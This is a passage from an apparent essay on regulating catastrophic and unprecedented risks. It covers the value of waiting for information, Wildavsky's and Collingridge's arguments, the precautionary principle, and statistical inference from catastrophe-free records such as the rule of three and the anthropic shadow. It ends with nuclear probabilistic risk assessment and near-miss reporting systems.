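This figure would be the same if the possible loss were a million units, because society never takes the gamble.

Waiting helps only if it produces information about the danger. If only deployment can reveal the danger, society knows no more in the second period than in the first. Deploying in the second period would gain 5 at an expected loss of 10, so society would do better never to deploy, and waiting has no value. Advice to "wait and see" about a global catastrophe usually has this weakness, because waiting may reveal nothing.

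Most research falls between these extremes. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm, but detects a real danger only with probability q. If society waits and deploys whenever the test finds nothing, the value is

9.95q − 5

A test is worth waiting for only if it detects at least a little over half of real dangers. A test that detects 90% makes waiting worth about 3.96, but one that detects 40% is useless here, because the risk remaining after a clean result is still too high to accept. The case for delay therefore depends on how well simulations, near misses and other substitutes for experience detect real dangers.

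If deployment is the only test, people may run it too often. Fikri Pitsuwan, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, models generations that decide in turn whether to experiment with a risky technology. Each generation keeps the benefits of its own experiments, but everyone shares the cost of a disaster. When an experiment does no harm, the next generation takes this as good news and is more willing to experiment. The result is more experimentation than would be best for all of them together. A risk that looks tolerable in one decision can become very large over many. If a hundred separate technologies each carried a 1% chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving them all would be

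0.99^100 ≈ 37%

### Wildavsky's case for making mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought a society that refuses such gambles may end up in more danger. He argued this most famously in *Searching for Safety* (1988), but the main ideas are already in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote to *American Scientist* after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. By "trial without error" he meant a rule that nobody may try something new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Nobody can give that guarantee, so the rule would forbid all new activities. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would certainly have failed such a test.

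In his view, people discover how to make things safe by trial and error. Early models are rarely reliable, and engineers make later ones safer by finding out what goes wrong. If a government stops a technology after its first accident, nobody builds the safer versions, and people keep living with whatever dangers the technology might have replaced.

Smallpox inoculation, which is not Wildavsky's example, shows how much good a rule against harmful trials could prevent. During an epidemic in Boston in 1721, the physician Zabdiel Boylston deliberately gave more than 200 people what he hoped would be a mild case of smallpox. About 2% of them died, compared with about 14% of people who caught the disease naturally. The rule would have forbidden inoculation, because it killed some people who had been healthy and patients could infect their neighbours. It might also have delayed vaccination, since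 Edward Jenner used inoculation to check that the first vaccine worked.

Wildavsky also argued that precaution uses up resources that people will need when something unexpected happens. Possible harms are endless, and proving that none will occur means ruling out one hypothesis after another. Only large organizations can afford this, so small competitors disappear and everyone comes to depend on the same few designs and responses. If those turn out to be wrong, the failure is much bigger. Future generations also inherit less wealth, and richer societies tend to be healthier and safer. Martin Katzman, in a sympathetic review of *Searching for Safety*, agreed that wealth makes people safer on average but doubted that every extra dollar does. Utah, for example, was poorer than Nevada but had much higher life expectancy.

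Wildavsky wanted societies to rely more on *resilience*, the capacity to recover from harm after it occurs, instead of trying to anticipate every danger. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, he still preferred anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Where they lack either, he thought anticipation might do more harm than good. This view challenges the case for precautions against unprecedented risks, because people are worst at predicting those.

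### When errors cannot be kept small

Wildavsky's case for trial and error is very strong when errors stay small. In passages that Short quotes, Wildavsky recommends sampling the unknown "in small doses" and says that a system as a whole stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. One airline or drug company can fail while the rest learn from it. He adds that a backup works only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the thing it backs up.

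Global catastrophes don't meet these assumptions. If an engineered virus escapes from one laboratory, it can reach countries that have no such laboratories and never agreed to the experiment. A risk taken in one place can therefore devastate the whole world, leaving no unaffected countries to learn from the mistake.

Wildavsky recognized that there could be exceptions. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) says that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Ten years later, Wildavsky still accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His disagreement with people who fear global catastrophes is therefore mostly about how many exceptions there are and who can identify them.

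Wildavsky could reply that experts are bad at identifying which trials could be catastrophic. People have predicted disaster from many technologies that turned out to be useful, and if regulators stop everything that someone calls catastrophic, little trial and error will be left. This is a good reason to demand evidence before regulating. But if experts are bad at identifying catastrophic trials, we should also doubt them when they say a trial is safe.

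He could also reply that resilience helps against catastrophes that nobody foresaw. A factory that can quickly produce a new vaccine is useful whether the next virus comes from a bat or a laboratory. This seems right for catastrophes that unfold slowly enough for people to respond, and it is a reason to spend on general preparedness as well as on specific threats. But resilience does not help if society cannot recover from the first failure.

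A third possible reply is based on the historical record. Wildavsky argued that since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short objected that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that government monitoring of public health deserves some of the credit. A good record is also weaker evidence about extinction risk than it appears, because no society could look back on a record that included its own extinction.

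### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that agrees with all this still has to decide when to step in. David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, argued in 1980 that there may be no good time. Genus and Stirling quote his explanation in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. A new technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" because companies have invested in the technology and people have organized their lives around it.

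Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), for example, were already in large-scale use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. Parson finds that nearly all the hardest environmental disputes of the past half-century arose the same way, when scientists discovered that something everyone thought harmless was causing damage by a mechanism nobody had known about.

The dilemma is often milder. A new engine may burn fuel in a new way, but chemists already understand the pollutants in its exhaust, so regulators can predict much of the harm. Parson also notes that when the danger comes from scientific research, governments know little about the risk but have unusually strong control over the research. They fund much of it, the researchers mostly know one another, and a funding agency can pause a project before any industry depends on it.

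For a sudden catastrophe, however, the dilemma is worse than Collingridge's version. In his account, a society that waits loses control but at least gains knowledge. Suppose instead that a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that it does no visible harm in its first 500 years is

0.999^500 ≈ 61%

During that time companies would build factories, workers would train for new jobs and voters would get used to the products. Society would lose control without learning much about the danger.

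Collingridge recommended keeping several technologies available, preferring small units that are cheap to replace, and choosing options whose mistakes people can find and correct quickly. He also thought that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Wildavsky valued small steps too, but Collingridge's rule also covers cases where they are impossible.

Those cases are not always obvious. One cheap experiment on a dangerous virus may seem like a small step for a laboratory. But a virus that spreads between people can cause an epidemic even if only a tiny amount escapes, so a small experiment could still lead to a very large error.

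### Precautions that cause other risks

Stopping a dangerous activity can also make people turn to something worse. Parson's figures on electricity show how. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and projections suggest that about 4,000 more will die early from cancer. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. Dividing one by the other gives

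13,200 ÷ 4,035 ≈ 3.3

so American coal plants killed more people that year than three Chernobyls would have. A country that burns coal because it fears reactor accidents may be choosing the greater danger.

But this comparison covers only deaths from accidents and air pollution. Parson counts the diversion of nuclear materials to weapons among the most serious unresolved risks of nuclear power, and a nuclear war could kill far more people than coal smoke. Burning coal also warms the climate. Someone who cares mainly about global catastrophes would have to compare these larger risks, which are much harder to estimate.

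Precautions against a catastrophe can backfire too, as with the deflected asteroid, and Wiener's 2005 review gives other examples. A tax on greenhouse gases might push energy companies towards a new power source with its own tiny risk of catastrophe. A war to disarm a state that supports terrorists might cause enough chaos for someone to steal biological weapons. Wiener argued that it would be inconsistent to worry about one unlikely catastrophe but ignore those that a precaution could cause. He recommended looking for measures that reduce several risks at once, rather than doing nothing. Better ventilation in public buildings, for example, would help against both natural and engineered pandemics.

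Research on dangerous pathogens is a harder case, because the same experiment might help prevent one pandemic and start another. Option value doesn't settle whether to ban such experiments, because although a ban leaves scientists free to do them later, if a natural pandemic comes first, they will have lost time they could have spent preparing for it.

### Precaution against everything

Many laws and treaties include some version of the *precautionary principle*. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This version is modest because it requires a serious threat and a measure worth its cost. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown it is safe.

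Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because they rule out anything that might cause harm. For example, releasing a new drug might harm people, but so might withholding it.

People can imagine an unlimited number of catastrophes, and according to Wiener's review, the number of scenarios grows as less probable ones are considered. If the end of all life counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it has an infinite expected loss. A 1 in 10 chance then looks no worse than a 1 in 10 trillion chance, so governments can't set priorities. Treating the loss as enormous but finite avoids this problem, although people will disagree about how large it is.

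Cautious estimates can also distort priorities. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, describe how health regulators who are unsure of a risk tend to use the higher estimate even if it is much less likely to be right. Suppose regulators know that one chemical causes cancer in 1 person in 20,000. For a second chemical, there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. Regulators who use the high estimate will treat the second chemical as twice as dangerous as the first, but the first is expected to cause about 2.6 times as many cancers as the second.

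This is an objection to exaggerating probabilities, not to taking large losses seriously. A calculation done honestly already includes the small chance of a very bad outcome. Wildavsky made a similar point in his letter, complaining that people weigh how bad each outcome would be in a risk assessment and then ask for extra conservatism.

The public can also tire of precautions. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) discusses an island whose residents have to evacuate whenever there is a 5% chance of a disastrous hurricane. At those odds, 19 evacuations in 20 are unnecessary, and residents may start to ignore the warnings. But a warning system that never raised a false alarm would miss some real disasters.

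Stirling (2016) argues that much of the criticism of precaution has more to do with the power of vested interests in regulation than with any flaw in precaution. That may well explain why some critics object, but it doesn't show that their arguments are wrong. Stirling also argues that precaution is compatible with ordinary risk assessment where the conditions for it hold. This is a better answer to the charge that precaution leads to paralysis, because it lets regulators compare harms on both sides and save special treatment for cases where comparison fails.

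### Which precautions the argument supports

When a single mistake could spread without limit and people can't test an activity safely on a small scale, governments can't rely on learning from error, so they have good reason to regulate before the first disaster. The case is much weaker for ordinary new products, and strict rules for all of them would have the drawbacks that Wildavsky described.

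The case against relying on trial and error doesn't favour bans over other precautions. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that trying to eliminate a source of catastrophe is often undesirable, because the benefits of the activity may outweigh the remaining risk. Morone and Woodhouse found American regulators using several milder strategies, such as limiting the damage from failures, assuming the worst where knowledge is poor, and testing instead of waiting for experience. Some of these leave room for trial and error on a smaller scale. The escape of a pandemic virus would be too dangerous a way to learn, but engineers can learn from a faulty air filter in a laboratory that holds no virus, repeating the test as often as they like.

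Finally, the argument doesn't tell a government how likely the catastrophe is, and the right decision can depend heavily on that. If the chance of losing 1,000 units in the earlier example were 0.1% instead of 1%, deploying the technology now would be worth

5 + 5 − (0.1% × 1,000) = 9

while waiting for a perfect test would be worth just under 5. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance of disaster is above about 0.5%. Two experts who put it at 0.1% and 1% could agree about everything else and still give opposite advice, and neither could point to a past catastrophe to show who was right.

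## What a record without catastrophe shows about the risk

If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, the time the world has gone without one is some evidence about who is right. The world has gone about 80 years without all-out nuclear war. The chance of that would be 45% if the yearly risk were 1%, and 92% if it were 0.1%. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely should now be about 67% confident in the lower one.

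That is a modest shift for 80 years of evidence. The same record is strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year, which would have left less than a 2% chance of avoiding war for 80 years. But it gives little reason to prefer a risk of 1 in a million a year to one of 1 in 1,000, because 80 years without war were very likely at either rate.

### The rule of three and Laplace's rule

Surgeons have a similar problem with complications they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised them to remember the *rule of three*. If something has not happened in n operations, or n years, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. The bound is the probability p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

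(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n. With 80 years without a nuclear war, this approximation gives 3.75%, and the exact solution is 3.7%. At a risk of 3.7% a year, a nuclear war within 20 years would be slightly more likely than not. The record is not evidence that the risk is that high, but it doesn't rule it out.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a different rule. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

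(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no wars in 80 years, the chance of one next year is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

The two results differ mainly because they measure different things. The rule of three gives the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with the record. Laplace's rule gives an average over all possible risks, weighted by how plausible each one is given that record. Under Laplace's assumptions, the 95% upper bound is 3.6%, almost the same as the result from the rule of three.

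Laplace assumed that, before any evidence, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This implies a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year, which few people would accept for most new technologies. Another common starting assumption, which gives extra weight to probabilities near 0 and near 1, leads to about 0.6% for next year instead of Laplace's 1.2%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends starting from what people know about the danger.

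*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that treating the rule of three's upper bound as an estimate can make comparisons incoherent. For example, suppose one operation has killed none of 100 patients and another has killed two of 100. A hospital that uses the rule only for the first will put their risks at 3% and 2%, and choose the second despite its worse record.

Even a long clean record can fail to settle a decision. *The First Positive* considers a medical test for a rare condition, with no false positives in 13,000 results. If the true false-positive rate is zero, everyone who tests positive has the condition, but if it is at the upper bound of 3 in 13,000, only 1.7% do.

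### When the danger is new or changing

Both rules assume that the risk is the same every year, and both need a reasonably long record. For a three-year-old technology, the exact upper bound is 63% a year and Laplace's rule gives 20%, so the record is almost no help. Regulators could look at older technologies instead, but then the estimate depends on which ones they consider similar.

A growing risk is harder to notice. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe has doubled every ten years for 80 years. Most of the quiet years then date from when the risk was much lower, and the upper bound for next year is about 20%, compared with 3.7% if the risk had stayed constant. Conversely, if governments have made nuclear war less likely since the Cold War, the early decades of the record make today's risk look higher than it is.

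### Does survival hide the danger?

Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years. By the rule of three, the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is therefore below about 1 in 67,000, with 95% confidence. But humans could not have observed a record that included their own extinction.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look too safe. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. By Bayes' rule, the chance that there was an eruption, given that we exist, is

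(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 1/11

Suppose a volcano erupts on 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets, and people survive on only 50 of those 500. That leaves 550 planets with people, of which 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 50%, which is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate from their own history.

The effect is larger for deadlier events. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history. The argument matters much less for catastrophes that humanity would probably survive. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving an eruption, the factor would fall from 5.5 to 1.06. Evidence from elsewhere, such as exploding stars in other galaxies, also reduces the problem.

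Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record needs no such correction. The factor of 5.5 comes from starting with a known chance of eruption and working out what survivors would see. Researchers instead know what happened and want to work out the chance. For them, humanity's survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare.

As an example (not Thomas's own), suppose people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11, and they know that people survive 10% of eruptions.

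| Evidence | Chance of eruption it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 1/11 | 281 to 1 |
| Given that they survived, there was one eruption | 1/2 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11 | 72 to 1 |

Survivors should expect to find few eruptions even if eruptions are common, so finding one is evidence that they are common. But if eruptions were that common, people would probably not have survived at all. Thomas thinks the argument for an anthropic shadow neglects the fact that people survived, which is much stronger evidence. Given both pieces of evidence, the best estimate is the observed frequency.

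Thomas thinks our survival can be evidence about the risk even though we could not have observed anything else. A researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 and finds that they all eat a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet. But if the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks our situation is more like the second case, and imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would exist whatever happened here. The Martian could have found a dead planet, so she can count our survival as evidence. A human who knows the same facts about the Earth should reach the same conclusion.

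Thomas's argument is hard to answer, since it would be odd if two people with the same facts had to disagree about volcanoes because they lived on different planets. But it also requires the Martian to treat eruptions like coin tosses, even though eruptions affect how many people ever exist. Some theories about how to reason from one's own existence reject that assumption, and Thomas expects it to remain controversial.

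This dispute matters less for nuclear war or engineered pandemics. People have faced these dangers for only a tiny part of the last 200,000 years, and Ćirković and colleagues agree that we can generally learn little about human-made risks from such a long history.

### When the argument for safety may be wrong

If the record is too short, scientists can try to calculate a risk from theory. Before an American particle accelerator called the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a dangerous strangelet was less than 2 in a billion per year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of catastrophe is

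P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The total is then

(1 in a billion × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 1 in a million

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

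A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

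Ord and colleagues' main example of a flawed safety argument is less clear. Physicists had argued that accelerators are safe partly because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years without destroying them. The American collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that we would observe this record however dangerous such collisions were. They corrected for the problem and still found a very low risk. But their objection is another version of the anthropic shadow, and if Thomas is right, there was nothing to correct. Either way, some experts were wrong about how to assess a risk to the whole planet.

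The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be about 2 in a billion, close to the report's figure. So the formula gives a reason to distrust very small estimates, but not a reliable way to replace them. The distrust seems most justified for the smallest estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. It is hard to believe that any human argument is reliable enough to support that figure.

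Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also note that independent arguments can greatly reduce the risk of error. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the safety case for the Geneva collider, physicists argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate, and that if they did not, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

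The collider started up in late 2009 and has not destroyed the Earth. This is almost no help in deciding whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

### When the worst cases dominate

A cost-benefit analysis also needs the probability of each possible size of loss, and there is little or no data on the largest ones. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this lack of data is itself a reason to take extreme losses more seriously. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a known average and spread, the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations below average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If we have to estimate the average and spread from ten observations, the chance is about 1 in 2,000, because the true spread may be much larger than our estimate. Weitzman calls a distribution *fat-tailed* if the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly enough as they get worse.

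When a risk has fat tails, the worst cases can account for most of the expected loss. For example, if each possible loss is ten times as large as the one before but only a fifth as likely, it adds twice as much to the expected loss.

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 0.08 |

Each row adds more than the one above it, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. Weitzman (2009) proved a more general result of this kind, the *dismal theorem*, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. If losses have no upper limit and people care more about each dollar as they become poorer, the amount worth giving up now to guarantee some future consumption grows without limit. No finite amount of data prevents this.

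Weitzman did not think society should spend everything it has on prevention. The infinite answer disappears if one caps the loss at, for example, the value of civilization.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a simplified model in which it holds if

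α > k + 1

α measures how strongly people want to avoid risk, and k measures how quickly a collapse in consumption becomes less likely as it gets more severe. Nordhaus looked at falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than 70%, k was about 2.4, so the theorem would apply only if α were above 3.4. Weitzman considered 2 a plausible value for α.

Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that the loss has no limit. That assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of it hitting the Earth is 10^−1,000,000. This is a strong reason not to take the infinite result literally. The evidence on output is weaker, because those 188 countries did not go through a global catastrophe in that period, so we may learn little from their history about how likely the worst outcomes are.

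Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He agreed that the infinity is easy to remove, but argued that the result would still depend on arbitrary choices about extreme cases. He compared the problem to the Cuban missile crisis, when people were right to worry about nuclear war although nobody knew how likely it was.

Nordhaus suggests a test for whether extreme cases should affect policy. Planners who write building rules for a 1-in-100-year earthquake can repeat the analysis for a 1-in-1,000-year earthquake, then a 1-in-10,000-year one. If the best rule hardly changes, they can ignore the more extreme cases. If it keeps changing, the worst cases dominate the analysis, which has no stable answer. The test should compare policies as well as losses, because a disaster that no policy could prevent is not a reason to prefer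 one policy to another.

### What a regulator can infer

Regulators can use a long record without a catastrophe to reject high estimates of a risk, provided that conditions have not changed much, but not to show that the risk of a global catastrophe is acceptably low. An activity with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people causes 800,000 expected deaths a year. Under the rule of three, regulators would need 30,000 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound on the annual chance down to 1 in 10,000.

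Companies may be able to quote a lower risk by counting each laboratory separately, but this doesn't lower the bound on the total risk. If 50 laboratories have worked with dangerous viruses for 20 years without starting a pandemic, their record covers 1,000 laboratory-years, and the upper bound is 0.3% per laboratory per year. Across all 50, that is still about 15% a year, the same bound that 20 years without a pandemic gives (3/20). If the number of laboratories then doubles, the bound on the total risk doubles too.

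A clean record is not a sign of danger either. A regulator who treats the upper bound on the risk as the best estimate makes the same mistake as the overcautious health regulators Nichols and Zeckhauser described. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be candid than conservative. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a theory about a catastrophe also predicts smaller, more common accidents, regulators can test the theory by checking whether those accidents happen as often as it predicts.

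Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record was compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to support them either. But they knew that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals on earlier flights, and this was better evidence about the next launch than 24 safe landings.

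## How well substitutes for experience have worked

The *Challenger* engineers had only a few damaged seals as evidence, but regulators have more systematic ways to learn about a disaster before it happens. They can calculate its probability from smaller failures, collect reports of near misses, rehearse the response or ask forecasters how likely it is.

Any of these methods can fail to identify the danger. Even when one identifies it, people may do nothing, and in that case a better method would not have helped.

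### Building an accident from smaller failures

By the early 1970s, commercial reactors of the main American types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. Officials had been relying on a poll of experts that put the chance of a very severe accident at about 1 in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The officials admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

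The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used *probabilistic risk assessment* instead of a poll. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of 60 people. They used *event trees*, which start with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system then works. To estimate how often a safety system fails, they used *fault trees*, which trace its failure back to broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes. Pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to count the failures, so they can estimate the chance of a meltdown even if there has never been one.

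Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the yearly chance of losing all cooling is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flood or maintenance mistake disables both pumps. The total rises to about 1.1 in a million, 11 times as high. The result can therefore depend mostly on shared causes of failure, which are harder to foresee than a broken pump.

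Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and concluded that most meltdowns would kill nobody. Their summary compared the risk of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people with that of a meteorite doing so. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but criticized the summary for understating how uncertain the numbers were. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock describes risk assessment as dead for the next two months.

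In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours while operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Regulators had prepared mainly for large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major dangers. The team had also expected most meltdowns to release little radiation, as this one did. But according to a 2016 NRC history, the team had analysed a different reactor design and had not considered that operators might turn off pumps they needed.

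The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for not using the 1975 Reactor Safety Study systematically. It argued that, on the study's figures, such an accident should have been expected within the more than 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. That seems too strong if it means a meltdown, since the study's overall estimate implies only about a 2% chance of a meltdown over 400 reactor-years, but it is more plausible for small leaks. Either way, the NRC had a warning about small leaks and made little use of it.

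Rasmussen's team also warned of a *station blackout*, in which a plant loses both its outside electricity and its backup generators. The NRC did not issue a rule on blackouts until 1988. In 2011, a tsunami caused blackouts at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The wave disabled most of the backups at once. Failure rates that treat each backup as independent are misleading when one event can disable several. In 2008, the plant owner's engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, but the plant's defences were designed for less than 6 metres. Managers asked for more research instead of building a higher wall.

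### Calculated and observed meltdowns

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, compared calculated risks with the world's accident record. Under international guidelines, the core-damage rate should be no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year at old plants and 1 in 100,000 at new ones. At the lower rate, the expected number of core-damage accidents in the world's 15,000 reactor-years was 0.15. Five reactors suffered core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This implies a rate of about 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

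How badly the calculations failed depends on what counts as an accident. The table shows the chance of having at least as many accidents as actually happened, assuming accidents occur independently and at a constant rate.

| Accidents counted | If the rate were 1 in 20,000, as in the 1975 study | If the rate were 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Five damaged reactors | 0.1% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Three accidents, with Fukushima as one | 4% | 0.05% |
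| Two accidents, leaving out Chernobyl | 17% | 1% |

The first row counts the three Fukushima reactors separately, which is unfair to the estimates because the reactors did not fail independently. There is also a case for leaving out Chernobyl, because its Soviet design was unlike the reactors that Rasmussen's team studied. The 1975 estimate is compatible with the record on the count most favorable to it. The rate calculated for new plants is incompatible even on that count, but few of the plants in the record were new, so this is not a fair test of modern calculations.

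Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the American core-damage rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, and that the actual risk at recent American plants may be close to the calculated risk. The estimated rate for Japan, South Korea and India together would be similar to the Western rate if a few Japanese accidents caused by natural disasters were excluded. A risk estimate that omits tsunamis or includes only small ones can be far too low, even if the rest of the calculation is accurate.

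Analysts can never prove that they have thought of every accident sequence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's models did not include 30% of the near misses that posed a non-negligible risk at American nuclear plants between 2000 and 2010. More detail does not necessarily fix this. The assessment for one Swiss plant has more than 10,000 pages and millions of accident sequences, and only highly specialized experts can try to understand all of it.

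Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists found that similar nuclear plants could have very different calculated risks. The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas and the Callaway plant in Missouri have the same design, but in Callaway's assessment some events were 10 to 20 times as likely to damage the core as in Wolf Creek's. In Tennessee, analysts first calculated that an accident was 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at its sister plant, then revised this to about twice as likely. Regulators should not rely on the absolute numbers if two teams can disagree by a factor of ten about nearly identical plants.

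The method is better at finding a plant's weak points than at estimating its total risk, because it can compare two possible repairs correctly even when its estimate of the total is wrong. For example, the owners of Switzerland's Beznau plant spent about half a billion dollars on safety systems in protected bunkers, and the plant's calculated risk then fell sharply.

### Learning from near misses

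In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. The crew's airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA instead of to the regulator, which could suspend a pilot's licence. NASA removes their names and alerts the industry to hazards. To encourage reporting, the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

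It is hard to show that the system reduced accidents. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. But aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment also improved over the decades, and there is no comparable group of airlines without a reporting system. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, since it rises both when flying gets riskier and when pilots become more willing to report.

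The run ended when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found 85 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Nobody had used the existing data to close the helicopter route.

The nuclear industry had missed a similar warning before Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at 9% power and someone closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote that at full power, fuel damage would have been possible and perhaps probable. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. Nobody passed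 the correct instructions to other plants, and 18 months later the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

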